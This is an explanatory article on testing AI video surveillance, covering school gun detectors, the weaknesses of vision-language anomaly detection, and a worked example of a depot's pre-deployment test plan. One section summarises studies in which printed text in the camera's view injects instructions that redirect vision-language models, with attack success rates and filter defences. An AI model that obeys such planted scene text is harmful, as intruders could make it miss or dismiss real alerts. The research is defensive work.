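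Few independent evaluations of ZeroEyes exist, and the Florida district, which pays $250,000 for its subscription, would not say whether the system had ever stopped a threat. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world. Maryland has begun a two-year official study of weapon detection in schools. According to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025), the study's first phase documented which types of system each district uses, and its published reports will omit details of individual schools.

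In 2024, the supplier Evolv settled a case with the US Federal Trade Commission, which had accused it of overstating how reliably its scanners detect weapons. The settlement barred the company from making unsupported claims and let schools cancel their contracts.

### One layer among several

Omnilert says that no single technology can prevent every act of violence and that its software should be one layer of a school's safety plan. This is reasonable up to a point. A layer is useful only if it catches something the others miss, and cameras might reveal a gun carried openly across a car park before the person carrying it reaches a scanner at the door. But Antioch had no metal detectors at the time, so the school had no other automatic way to detect a gun hidden until the last moment.

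David Riedman, who maintains a database of American school shootings, doubts that the software addresses a real need. In remarks reported by Futurism, he said he had never seen a school shooting "where there was a lack of notification" and that the money could have paid for a counsellor. Suppliers can answer that they are selling a warning before the first shot rather than notification during an attack. But Undark reports that there is little or no empirical evidence that such systems have prevented a shooting in a real school.

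Baltimore County's contract is worth $2.6 million over three years, or about $90 per camera per year. The subscription is a small burden compared with the effects of false alerts, which take up staff time and, most seriously, harm students. A month after the incident, Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where the police had found him. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union warns that frequent false alarms can expose children to needless lockdowns and policing, and that the systems may give schools a false sense of security.

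### Testing coverage, review and response separately

Holding a replica gun in front of one camera would not have revealed the problem at any of these three schools. To test coverage, a district can first mark on a floor plan which cameras have detection switched on. With the building closed and the police informed in advance, an authorised tester can then carry a replica along ordinary routes while a colleague records where an enabled camera captures it at a usable size. The district should count gaps as misses, even though the detector had no usable image to analyse.

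A supplier or district can test human reviewers by mixing recorded clips of known objects (replica guns, instruments, phones and food packets) into their normal queue, while keeping the clips isolated from the live alarm system so that none can trigger a response. The useful results are the share of guns that reviewers reject, the share of harmless objects that they approve, and how long they take. Repeating the test with still images from the same clips would show how much the video helps.

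To test the response chain, staff can send an alert marked as a drill, cancel it two minutes later, and ask a principal to open the original message after ten minutes. At least one drill should take place in the evening, because Kenwood's after-hours procedure sent the report through the local precinct. Staff should also check whether the original link now shows the cancellation and whether a police dispatcher can find out that the alert is no longer active. Baltimore County retrained its administrators and police partners in November 2025, and these drills would show whether the retraining worked.

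## Systems built on vision-language models, 2024 to 2026

A school's gun detector can only find guns. To add alerts about pupils climbing onto a roof, somebody must collect and label footage of climbing and train another network. With a vision-language model, an operator can type a description of the new event instead. Google brought this method to home cameras in 2026. Users describe an event in ordinary language, and the system can start an automated home routine when a camera detects it, according to Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations*.

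### From frames to an answer

A vision-language model usually receives only a few frames from each clip, whereas a detector usually processes a steady stream of them. An image encoder converts small squares of each frame into tokens, which are lists of numbers, and another network converts these into the format the language model uses for words. The language model processes the image tokens together with the written instruction and generates an answer, such as "yes" or a sentence describing the scene.

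The number of tokens limits how much video the model can process at once. If a system takes N frames with P tokens each and uses L tokens for text, it needs

N × P + L ≤ B

where B is the model's limit. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, give the example of a frame that produces a 14-by-14 grid of tokens, or 196. With a limit of 8,192, a model could take 40 such frames and have 352 tokens left for text. Many models shrink the grid to 7 by 7, which leaves 49 tokens per frame and makes room for 160 frames. Newer models have much higher limits, but every token still takes computing time, so a site with 200 cameras has to choose between more frames and more detail in each.

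### Detecting events without training on them

The main argument for these systems is that they can work on unfamiliar footage, where Rashidi's stored-features detector did no better than guessing. *MoG-VLM* (2026) uses motion to decide which frames to sample and is not trained on anomalies. It reached an AUC of 0.919 on XD-Violence and 0.879 on MSAD, where it beat the best trained detector in the comparison by almost three points.

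A site can also improve a model's results by giving it better instructions. Leng and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model on XD-Violence. Its average precision was 59.9% with no guidance, 68.5% with rules written by people, and 73.2% with rules that their method derived from labelled videos.

Asking several narrower questions also helps a model detect more abnormal videos. When Kim and colleagues asked a model about each UCF-Crime video as a whole, it detected 51% of the abnormal videos with no false alerts. When they asked separately about the setting, the objects and the order of events, and flagged a video if any answer was "yes", the model detected 69% with a precision of 93%. In one video, it missed a fight in a subway station when asked the single question but detected it when asked about the order of events.

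These results are good for systems with no training on the task, though the models may already have seen some of the test videos.

### Few false alerts and few detections

In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) cut test videos from two surveillance datasets, ShanghaiTech and CHAD, into clips of one to three seconds. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and inexpensive model, whether each clip was abnormal. They tried 13 wordings of the instruction, each with and without a list of events to look for. The table shows the highest detection rate in each case, with its precision.

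| Footage and instruction | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech, general instruction | 17.8% | 82.4% |
| ShanghaiTech, events listed | 53.3% | 81.2% |
| CHAD, general instruction | 16.3% | 92.7% |
| CHAD, events listed | 33.6% | 90.2% |

These are the best results from 13 wordings and three clip lengths, so a site that writes a single instruction should expect worse. On three-second clips from ShanghaiTech, the model detected fewer than 7% of the abnormal clips with 11 of the 13 general instructions. Several instructions had a precision of 100%, but only because the model hardly ever raised an alert.

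The 81% precision would not carry over to a real site. If half of the test clips were abnormal, that precision and a detection rate of 53.3% imply that the model wrongly flagged about 12% of normal clips. At that rate, a camera producing 28,800 three-second clips a day would raise about 3,600 false alerts a day.

*Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a "normality bias", in which models fail to recognise crimes or describe them too mildly. It attributes this partly to the scarcity of crime footage in the models' training data. The large gain from listing the events supports this explanation, since the model could evidently recognise many of them once told what to look for. But Yao and colleagues took the list from the datasets' labels. An operator would have to think of the events in advance, which is hardest for the unfamiliar ones these systems are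 supposed to catch.

A narrow instruction can also make a model omit things it would otherwise report. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, pasted a star or a faint disc onto chest images and asked four models to count the ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, but nearly always did when asked to describe everything in the image. Two Claude models mentioned it about half the time while counting. The test used only 12 original images and no security footage, but a model told to look for people climbing a fence might similarly fail to report smoke behind them.

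In a separate test of 24 written scenarios, Shin added a second check with an open-ended question, and this recovered every omitted finding. A site could likewise run an open-ended question alongside its list of events, though this would take more computing and probably raise more false alerts.

### A short event between two frames

Suppose a man drops over a fence in two seconds, and the system samples one frame every ten seconds. A frame captures him only if he starts within the two seconds before it. If he is equally likely to start at any moment, the chance that the whole event falls between frames is

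1 − 2/10 = 80%

An event lasting d seconds falls between frames s seconds apart with probability 1 − d/s, or zero if d is at least s.

| Time between frames | Chance of missing a two-second event | Frames that show a detected event | Frames per camera per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 80% | 1 | 8,640 |
| 5 seconds | 60% | 1 | 17,280 |
| 2 seconds | 0% | 1 | 43,200 |
| 1 second | 0% | 2 | 86,400 |

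One frame of a man on top of a fence doesn't show whether he is climbing in or out, so even the two-second interval may be too long. The gap can also be much longer than ten seconds, because some models take a fixed number of frames from a video of any length. If a model takes 32 frames from an hour of footage, they are almost two minutes apart, and a two-second event would fall between them about 98% of the time.

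A common solution is to run the model only when something moves. Google's home cameras generate descriptions after detecting motion, and since November 2026 these can include sounds such as breaking glass, as Sharma (2026) reports in *Google Home cameras are getting smarter with audio-aware alerts*. Sound could reveal an event that the sampled frames miss. But relying on motion detection brings back an old weakness, because an intruder who crawls slowly enough may not trigger it, and then the model receives no images of him.

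Sampling more frames helps less than the table suggests. *Moment-Video* (2026) tested models on questions about very brief events. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26.9% correctly at one frame per second, 38.3% at five and 36.6% at 16. Human reviewers checked 300 of the questions and found that frames sampled at eight per second contained enough evidence to answer more than 90% of them. The open-weight models answered only 21% to 32% of those questions correctly, so most of their errors occurred after they had received the right frames.

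*FastBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which people identified the lowest frame rate at which they could still verify each answer. A security team could do the same with recordings of its own staged intrusions to find out what frame rate events at its site require.

### Small objects and overlooked clips

Compressing tokens can remove small objects. At ten metres, a pistol covers about 18 by 5 pixels of a 1,920-by-1,080 frame. If the model represents the frame with a 7-by-7 grid, each token covers about 42,000 pixels, and the pistol fills about 0.2% of that area. Averaging four tokens into one also weakens any detail that appears in only one of them.

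Cao and colleagues tested whether such losses lead models to overlook harmful content. They inserted clips of violence, crime or pornography into 200 ordinary videos in three ways, then asked five open models from 2024 whether each video contained that kind of content. The table shows how often, on average, the models wrongly answered no.

| How the harmful clip appeared | Violence | Crime | Pornography |
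|---|---|---|---|
| Full screen for four seconds | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| Small, in a corner, throughout the video | 98% | 87% | 76% |
| Half transparent, over the whole picture, throughout | 93% | 82% | 93% |

Sparse sampling explains only part of the first row. Sixteen frames from a two-minute video are about eight seconds apart, so a four-second clip would fall between them only half the time. Sparse sampling can't explain the other rows, because the harmful clip was in every frame. Cao and colleagues argue that the language model makes too little use of the information from the image encoder. In a comparison using one of the models, the encoder alone identified harmful videos much more accurately than the full system did.

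However, a model that answered no to every question would have an omission rate of 100%, so the rates reflect both failures of vision and a general tendency to answer no, like the one Yao and colleagues found. Cao and colleagues found that even correct answers were unreliable in the examples they examined. When they asked one model for the time of a theft in a video under two minutes long, it gave a time 59 minutes in.

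Someone standing in front of a camera cannot insert clips into its video, so the experiment is more relevant to software that summarises uploaded recordings. The full-screen test still matters for security because a real assault may also last four seconds in a long, otherwise uneventful recording. Cao and colleagues did not test commercial models.

### Brake lights, bears and invented actions

In 2026, a Wyze camera in Houston mistook the brake lights of a neighbour's car for flames and alerted its owner that the neighbour's house was on fire. Hindustan Times' *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, collects several such errors. A Ring camera on Long Island described a raccoon as a bear. In Florida, a Blink camera mistook a girl's reflection in a glass door for a person outside, and later identified its owner, who was sweeping in brown clothes,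 as a brown bear.

A camera's description of a scene can also be accurate but omit the important detail. When a man in Maine looked into his camera wearing a horror-film clown mask, the alert described him only as a person standing on the porch and looking around.

Some errors come from unfamiliar surroundings. An Australian user reported that Google's cameras labelled cats as raccoons and sometimes labelled kangaroos as people, according to Android Authority's *Gemini's camera AI thinks Aussie wildlife are people and cats are raccoons*. Australia has no wild raccoons, and the user had set the camera's location correctly.

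These reports do not show how common the errors are. Wyze says its descriptions are usually accurate, and with more than 13 million users, even a very low error rate would produce many such reports. But a detailed description can mislead more than a simple motion alert. "Motion detected" prompts the owner to look at the picture, whereas "house on fire" could lead somebody to call the fire brigade before looking.

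Descriptions can also include events that the camera never recorded. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) removed a segment from videos of people carrying out a series of actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct sequence from several answers 70% of the time. When it had to summarise the video, only 38% of its summaries described only the actions still visible. Another model marked the summaries, so the figures are approximate. A security report generated this way might state that a man put down a bag and left, even though the footage has a gap where that would have happened. An investigator would need the original footage to discover the error.

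### Text in the scene as an instruction

A vision-language model receives pictures and instructions as one sequence of tokens, and it may fail to keep them separate. Text on an object in front of the camera can therefore change the model's answer, as the operator's instruction does. An ordinary person detector has no language model, so text cannot affect it in this way.

Text can also mislead a model just by mislabelling something. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark in which misleading text in the scene lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average.

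*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on systems that act on camera images. The system closest to surveillance was CloudTrack, which uses drones. A detector finds vehicles, and a vision-language model checks them against a written description. On images the researchers had not used to prepare the attack, text in the scene produced the attacker's chosen answer 91% of the time with GPT-4o and 67% with InternVL, a smaller open model. Without the attack, the same answers appeared 0% and 15% of the time.

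With printed text and a small robot vehicle, the attacks succeeded 88% to 93% of the time against GPT-4o and 42% to 54% of the time against InternVL. In one case, GPT-4o mentioned the risk of a collision in its explanation but still output a command to move forward. The attacker in these tests knew the system's instructions and could test texts on the model beforehand, so it makes sense for a site to keep its own instructions private.

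An attacker can also succeed without any information about a model's internals. *Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such attacks on 12 models, using more than 200 photographs taken indoors with smart glasses. Success rates reached 96% in digital tests. In the photographs, the most vulnerable model, Qwen3-VL-235B, gave the attacker's answer 67% of the time at 1 metre and 29% at 2.5 metres. Most perimeter cameras are much farther from an intruder, but cameras at doors or ticket gates may be this close.

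Li and colleagues also built a filter that finds text in the image, estimates how likely each piece is to be a malicious instruction, and blurs the suspicious ones. On questions about whether a scene was safe, it reduced the attack success rate against Qwen3-VL-235B from 100% to 15%. They describe the test as preliminary and did not report attacks designed to get past the filter. Blurring can also remove useful text, such as the words on a warning sign. Burbano and colleagues proposed defences, including filters and further training, but did not test them.

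Whichever vision-language model a site uses, it can limit the damage from misleading text by letting the model add alerts but not cancel those from an ordinary detector. The text then cannot hide an intruder whom the detector has found. Systems that let the model dismiss alerts as false alarms lose this protection.

### What larger models improve

The best recent models seem to have less trouble with darkness. In GRAPE-Bench's real driving videos, GPT-5.6 Sol did almost as well on night scenes as overall. These models can also recognise many events without special training, which older detectors could not do.

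Brief events remain difficult for these models, and increasing model size alone helps little. In *Moment-Video*, the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 scored 25.7%, and a version almost 15 times larger scored 27.1%. Models can also still misjudge the direction of time. In one example from the *REVEAL* tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-nano both failed to detect that a video of somebody pouring water was reversed, although both detected an artificial blue tint in another video. Older action classifiers also made little use of frame order.

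Text in the scene is a new weakness, and larger models can be more vulnerable to it. The table shows the attack success rates Li and colleagues reported at 1 metre for pairs of related models.

| Smaller model | Success rate | Larger model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 26% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 29% | Qwen3-VL-235B | 67% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12% | GPT-4o | 26% |
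| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | Claude Sonnet 4 | 14% |

Larger models may be better at reading the text and following instructions, which would make both the operator's and the attacker's instructions more effective. But the low rates for both Claude models suggest that training matters as well as size. Developers have since released newer versions of several of these models, so a buyer would need to repeat the test on the version a product uses.

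Shin likewise found that larger models were not steadily better at reporting dangers that the instruction had not mentioned. When the instruction asked for a detailed assessment of a lung nodule, GPT-4o reported other life-threatening findings in 8% of the written cases, and the much smaller GPT-4o mini did so in 9%. One leading model in Shin's wider comparison kept reporting such dangers under a narrow instruction, so developers may be able to correct this weakness through training.

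## How a security team tests a system before deployment now

Published results rarely cover a buyer's own cameras, software version and staff, so a security team has to run its own test. In an invented example, a depot stores copper cable behind 800 metres of fence. Twenty fixed cameras each watch about 40 metres of a sterile strip inside the fence. From 6 p.m. to 6 a.m., the software should raise an alert for anyone in the strip. One operator and one guard are on duty.

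### The asset, the threat and the rules

Testing starts with a written "operational requirement", which CPNI recommends preparing at two levels. Level 1 records what the site is protecting, from whom, where it is vulnerable and what would count as success. Level 2 covers a single measure, such as the cameras, and becomes the specification for testing it. ProtectUK, a British police website on protective security, lists several functions of security cameras, including deterring, detecting and tracking intruders and recording evidence. Each function needs its own test, and the depot's team is testing detection.

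The team assumes the attackers are two or three thieves who come at night. The thieves can watch the site for weeks and may have talked to a former employee, but they have no access to the software. Cybersecurity staff need to test separately how the camera network withstands attacks, because networked cameras are "highly functional computers", according to *Introduction to NCST* by the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), CPNI's successor.

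The depot's owner then signs an authorisation that names the testers, dates, places and permitted actions. The supplier agrees to it too, because a licence may restrict testing. The guard and the local police know when each session starts and ends, and everyone knows a phrase that stops it. Testers enter the strip through a gate instead of climbing the fence, and a safety officer halts vehicles nearby. An extra guard covers the rest of the site in case a real thief arrives during a session.

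The recordings will also show drivers, neighbours and passers-by, so the team decides beforehand who may see the footage and when to delete it. For this, it uses the checklists in the British data protection regulator's guidance on video surveillance (ICO's *About this guidance*).

### A baseline before anybody acts

OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from a software security non-profit, advises testers to confirm that a system's controls work under normal conditions before they try to defeat it. Otherwise, they cannot tell a control that fails under attack from one that never worked.

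The depot's team first checks the camera images. A colleague carries a Rotakin, a standard test target 1.6 metres high, around the whole perimeter, and the team confirms that the target fills at least 10% of the screen height everywhere. Thermal cameras need a different target, the Thermakin, because a Rotakin has no contrast in the thermal band. CPNI also recommends checking recordings one minute, one hour, one day, one week and one month after they were made, in case the recorder has degraded them.

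Next comes the limit on false alarms. The manager decides that the operator can spend 15 minutes a night on them. Timed trials show that each takes 2.5 minutes, including the replay, a look at the live view and the log entry. The limit is therefore

15 / 2.5 = 6 false alarms a night

or 0.3 per camera. CPNI's guidance is that most perimeter systems should raise fewer than 10 per kilometre per day, which would allow this site up to eight. The depot's limit is lower because its operator works alone. The team adds a limit of eight in any one hour, which would take 20 minutes to clear, because a storm could cause 20 false alarms in an hour yet raise a four-week average by less than one a night.

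The installer then freezes the settings and the system runs for 28 nights. If the true average were exactly 6 false alarms a night, the team would expect 168 in total. To be 95% confident that the average is below 6, the team needs a count of 146 or fewer. That threshold assumes that the alarms arrive independently, but one windy night can cause dozens, so the team also looks at how the count varies from night to night. The depot's system produces 131 false alarms, or 4.7 a night, and passes.

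This result covers four weeks of one season. CPNI says that tuning video analytics often takes more than a year, because some conditions occur only in particular seasons. The depot can start using the system after a month, but it won't yet know the false alarm rate for a full year.

### Four hundred planned crossings

Three kinds of light, three kinds of weather, two distances, two levels of crowding and two ways of moving give 72 combinations. Testing each combination once on each of 20 cameras would take 1,440 crossings, so the team instead chooses five conditions for which it wants separate results.

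| Condition | Light | Weather | Yard beside the strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | Dark, lamps on | Dry | Empty |
| Wet night | Dark, lamps on | Rain | Empty |
| Dusk or dawn | Changing | Dry | Empty |
| Weekend day | Daylight | Dry | Empty |
| Night loading | Dark, headlights | Dry | Lorries and staff |

In each condition, a tester crosses every camera's zone four times, once walking and once crawling at each end, near and far. That makes 80 crossings per condition and 400 in all. At five minutes each, they take about 33 hours.

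Each condition needs four sessions on different dates. In each session, testers cross once at each camera, in random order. This spreads the 80 crossings over four days' weather, which makes them closer to independent. The testers also vary in height and clothing.

The team wants to be 95% confident that the system detects at least 90% of such crossings in every condition. By the binomial calculation used for perimeter alarms, the team can claim this if the system misses no more than three of 80 crossings.

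| Misses in 80 crossings | 95% lower bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96.3% |
| 1 | 94.2% |
| 2 | 92.3% |
| 3 | 90.6% |
| 4 | 88.9% |

A shorter test would use 29 crossings per condition and allow no misses. It supports the same claim but rejects good systems more often. A system that detects 99% of crossings would pass all five conditions only 23% of the time, compared with 96% if the test used 80 crossings per condition and allowed three misses in each. Suppliers have good reason to prefer the longer test, and so do buyers, since rejecting a good system also costs money.

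The team fixes these numbers before the first session, because adding crossings after a miss makes the test easier to pass. Suppose a site needs to show 95% detection and requires no misses in 60 crossings, but the system misses one. The site might add 33 crossings, because one miss in 93 also supports 95%. That gives the system two chances to pass, so a system with a true detection rate of exactly 95% would pass about 7% of the time instead of 5%.

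A second rule is meant to catch weak spots. Whenever the system misses a crossing, testers repeat it ten times at the same place in similar conditions. The system fails if it misses three or more of the ten, whatever its average. This would happen only about 1% of the time if the true detection rate at that spot were 95%, but about 95% of the time if it were 50%. The repeats do not count towards the 80, because testers chose them after seeing a miss.

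### How one crossing changes the conclusion

Suppose the results are as follows.

| Condition | Detected | Lower bound | Average rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | 80 of 80 | 96.3% | Pass |
| Wet night | 77 of 80 | 90.6% | Pass |
| Dusk or dawn | 79 of 80 | 94.2% | Pass |
| Weekend day | 80 of 80 | 96.3% | Pass |
| Night loading | 78 of 80 | 92.3% | Pass |

On wet nights, one more miss would have lowered the bound to 88.9% and failed the system, even though its true detection rate would have been the same. If a report gives only "passed" and not the count, readers can't see how close the result was.

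The software detects 394 of the 400 planned crossings at the depot, but the result depends more on what happens when testers repeat the six it missed. Five of the misses turn out to be isolated. The sixth was a crawl in the rain at the far end of camera 14's zone, and the system misses seven of ten repeats. The depot therefore fails, because a thief needs only one place to cross, and one who has watched the site for weeks may have noticed which corner is darkest.

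Each camera had only 20 crossings across the five conditions, and even 20 detections out of 20 support a rate of just 86% for that camera. The test is therefore much more reliable for judging the whole site than for judging each camera. It also did not include fog, snow, or rain during loading. The depot's report lists these three conditions because OWASP's guide advises testers to report untested threats explicitly and to treat gaps in coverage as findings.

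### Sessions without a script

The planned crossings include only behaviour the team thought of in advance. In a free session, testers work under the same authorisation and safety rules but invent their own approaches, as the Marines did with DARPA's prototype. The depot invites two people not involved in the planning and gives them six hours on each of two nights. They may study the camera views, as a former employee could have done, but not the settings.

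They get through in three of 24 attempts, each time behind a wheeled cage that staff use to move cable. The software detects people but not cages. This is a serious finding, and the team can fix it with a rule that reports any large moving object in the strip after hours.

The system's 3 misses in 24 attempts can't be reported as a 12.5% miss rate for real intruders, because the figure depends on what the testers chose to do next. They used the cage a second and third time because it had worked once. If they had kept using it all night, the figure would have risen towards 100%, and if they had stopped after their first success, it would have been lower. A session with no successes would be equally hard to interpret, since it would show only that two people had not thought of anything that worked.

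The team can still measure the weakness afterwards. It writes the cage approach as a script, adds the new rule, and plans 29 crossings at different cameras and on different dates. The system fails the test if it misses any of them.

### When a computed attack is worth testing

The depot's team decides against testing adversarial patches. Most of the printed garments worked at a range of a few metres, and most of the depot's cameras would see an intruder from much farther away. The cage and the dark corner are also easier routes to the cable. The team records in its report that it did not test computed attacks, and explains why.

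A nuclear site or a data centre might decide differently, because its opponents could have the time and skill to prepare. It would commission a specialist laboratory to develop adversarial patterns using a copy of the supplier's model, under a contract that controls who keeps the patterns. On site, testers would compare a garment carrying an optimised pattern with a plain one and an ordinary printed one at realistic distances. They would test any defence with adaptive attacks and report those attacks using NIST's taxonomy or MITRE ATLAS.

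Any site whose system includes a vision-language model should also test misleading text, since a printed sign takes no computing to make. Above all, the team should check whether text in the scene can make the model dismiss an alert that the ordinary detector raised. These models may give different answers to the same input, so the team should follow OWASP's advice to repeat such tests. OWASP also advises using the same model version, instructions and settings as in live use. A successful attack on a supplier's general demonstration model is weak evidence that the same attack would work on the product the site will use.

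### A drill for the operator and the guard

A prompt alert is useful only if somebody acts on it in time. The depot's team times how long a tester takes to walk from the fence to the cable store, then adds the time the store's door is rated to withstand an attack, for a total of five minutes. The guard needs four minutes to reach the store from the farthest part of his round. That leaves one minute for the software to raise the alert and the operator to judge it.

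Over a month, the team runs 20 drills at different points in the shift. The operator knows drills will take place but not when. A test controller sits beside the telephone to stop any drill from being reported to the police. In 17 drills, the operator sends the guard to the right place within a minute. In the other three, the operator is away from the screen, letting a lorry through the gate.

Multiplying the observed rates for each stage, as the Sandia outline does, gives about 0.985 × 0.85 = 84% for the whole chain. The software now accounts for only a small part of the loss, so a better detector would barely help. Moving the gate controls next to the alarm screen would probably help more.

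Drills late in a shift are the most informative. Norton's *A smarter approach to security operations* cites a study in which 42 professional CCTV operators detected only about half of the target behaviours during a 90-minute video review. Norton works for a maker of video management software and uses the study to argue for automatic alerts. The argument is fair up to a point, since the realistic alternative to analytics is a tired person watching 20 video feeds. But the study tested people watching continuous video. Judging occasional alerts is a different task, and only a drill can measure the errors operators make when doing it.

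### From a failure to a fix

A useful failure report lets someone else reproduce the miss. For camera 14, it gives the software version, settings, time, rainfall, light level, and the tester's distance and movement, with the original footage attached. It also records that the failure recurred seven times in ten, and the stage at which it arose. The detector drew a box around the tester, but its confidence was 0.46, below the threshold of 0.5. The report also lists the person responsible for the repair and the date of the retest.

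The supplier suggests lowering the threshold on that camera to 0.4, which would probably detect the crawler but also cause more false alarms from foxes. The team measures the light instead and finds 1 lux at the far end of the zone, where CPNI recommends at least 3, because a lamp has failed. Once the lamp is replaced, testers make 29 new crossings there on four wet nights, and the system detects them all. The team also counts that camera's false alarms for another 28 nights, because brighter light attracts insects.

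The team retests on new dates with different testers. If the supplier has adjusted the software using the failed clips, good results on those clips show only that the adjustment worked on them. The team therefore gives the installer some of its recordings for tuning and keeps the rest, the held-out set, private. Once a held-out clip has influenced a setting, the team must move it to the tuning set and record a replacement.

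### Live tests or recorded clips

In old comments under an IPVM comparison of camera analytics, one reader complained that IPVM's live tests were not reproducible and depended on the weather that day, whereas the Home Office's library had more than 100 clips for a single scenario. IPVM replied that recorded video removes real differences between cameras, such as how they perform in low light. It was also unclear how to feed a clip to software that runs inside a camera. Another reader reported some success pointing cameras at a monitor under a black cloth.

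Replayed clips and live crossings catch different errors. Replayed clips can show whether a new software version still detects the same crossings, but they can't reveal that a new camera darkens the picture. The depot therefore uses recordings to compare versions and live crossings for acceptance tests. The monitor method has since become more widely accepted, and the 2026 international standard on testing video analytics has an annex on using an LED screen as a test target.

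### Testing again after a change

A pass applies only to the software, cameras and surroundings as they were on the test dates. The depot's contract requires the supplier to give notice of every update and to keep the old version available. The team has also agreed what action each change will trigger.

| Change | Recorded clips | Live crossings | False alarm count |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model or software version | All 400 | 80 in the worst condition | 28 nights, all cameras |
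| Moved or replaced camera | None, as the view is new | 29 at that camera | 28 nights, that camera |
| New season | None | 80 in its typical bad weather | 28 nights, all cameras |
| New threshold on one camera | That camera's clips | 29 at that camera | 28 nights, that camera |

After an update, the team replays its clips and compares the results clip by clip as well as in total. Suppose the old and new versions each miss six crossings, but only one of those crossings is missed by both. The detection rate is unchanged, yet five crossings that used to raise an alert no longer do. If all five are crawls in the rain, the update has made the system worse at detecting people who crawl across in the rain.

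Software that learns on site needs checks even when nobody installs anything new. CPNI warns that a system that learns to ignore false alarms can also learn to ignore regular behaviour that it should detect. It also says regular checks are especially important where the false alarm rate is very low, because an outage is easy to miss. The guard at the depot therefore walks through one camera's zone every night, which covers all 20 cameras in under three weeks.

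NPSA applies a similar idea to whole products in its *Perimeter Intrusion Detection Systems Evaluation Schemes*, where a pass lasts two years. The maker then submits a log of every change, and a test laboratory spends about two days comparing the changes with the current standard before recommending a document review, a partial re-evaluation or a full one. In the twelfth year, the product has to go through detection trials again. Renewal every two years is reasonable for a buried cable but looks slow for software whose supplier may replace the model several times a year.

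### The 2026 standard and the British schemes

In 2017, buyers had no way of assessing the available products, and work on an international test standard was under way, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Euralarm members help define video analytics standards* (2017). The resulting standard, IEC 62676-6, was published on 18 February 2026, and European standards bodies approved it unchanged in March. They have until 30 April 2027 to adopt it nationally and until 30 April 2029 to withdraw conflicting national standards. Britain has already published its own edition.

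The standard adds a "degree of difficulty" to the core and complex capabilities it grades. The difficulty levels cover indoor and outdoor scenes, night, cloud and strong shadow, camera shake, and partly hidden targets. The depot's matrix has no planned test for camera shake or partly hidden targets, so its team could usefully add them. The standard sets out separate procedures for sterile and non-sterile zones, with and without prepared "ground truth" (a record of what happened in the footage). It also includes tests of whether a product detects abnormal video and checks itself for faults. These functions might have shortened some of the outages at Willesden Green.

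The IEC standard's annexes draw on the Home Office's scenarios and on Korean and Chinese test schemes. None of its clause or annex titles mentions adversarial inputs or testers who try to defeat the system, so a good grade would be evidence of how the system performs in difficult conditions, but not of how well it resists a clever opponent. The IEC leaves product certification to independent bodies. Like other standards, this one binds a supplier only where a contract or a law refers to it.

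Britain's public benchmarking programme for video analytics, which began as i-LIDS, has shut down, and a consultation on a replacement was due to run until April 2025 (BRE Group's *CPNI Video Analytics Scheme*). No successor appears to have opened. NPSA still has a scheme for other perimeter sensors, with attack trials and false alarm trials over 250 to 254 days. The scheme grades products by the ability of the attackers they resist, but only government and critical infrastructure sites can see the grades. When NPSA last updated its page, in December 2023, the scheme was accepting new submissions only for sensors mounted on fences and other barriers.

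Another British standard, BS 8418, covers cameras that a detector activates and a remote centre monitors. The government lists it in *Recommended standards for the surveillance camera industry*. FMJ, a magazine for facilities managers, explains that two types of certified system qualify for a police reference number, so a depot that wants the police to respond has good reason to get the certificate. Inspectors use NSI's *BS 8418:2021 marking table* (2021) to award marks for areas including commissioning, detectors, tamper detection and fault reporting. The certificate shows that an installer has followed good practice, but the site still needs to run its own test crossings to learn how often the software detects a person.

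### Which cameras the EU's AI Act covers

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Suppliers must state each system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err. The article sets no minimum detection rate or number of trials.

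It applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and most intrusion detectors are probably not in that class. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Those most relevant to video are remote biometric identification (such as recognising faces in a crowd), sorting people by biometric traits, and recognising emotions. The list also includes monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during exams, and safety components of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

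The depot's software would not be on the list, because it protects cable and detects people without identifying them. (The Act would not apply to a British depot anyway, but it would apply to the same product sold in the EU.) A gun detector in a school corridor does not obviously match any listed use either, even though its errors can cause harm. The waterworks is harder to classify, because somebody would have to decide whether a perimeter detector is a safety component of the water supply or only guards the building.

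The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation, treat the list as exhaustive and use a system's intended purpose to decide whether it is on the list. A listed system stays on the list even if a person checks each alert. Components that work together for a listed purpose count as one system, so if the depot's supplier added a module to recognise known thieves by their faces, the combined product could become high-risk.

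These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and delayed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new start date as 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product law, such as a safety component of a lift. Until the duties apply, a buyer who wants evidence of robustness has to ask for it in the contract.

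### Little testing on the public record

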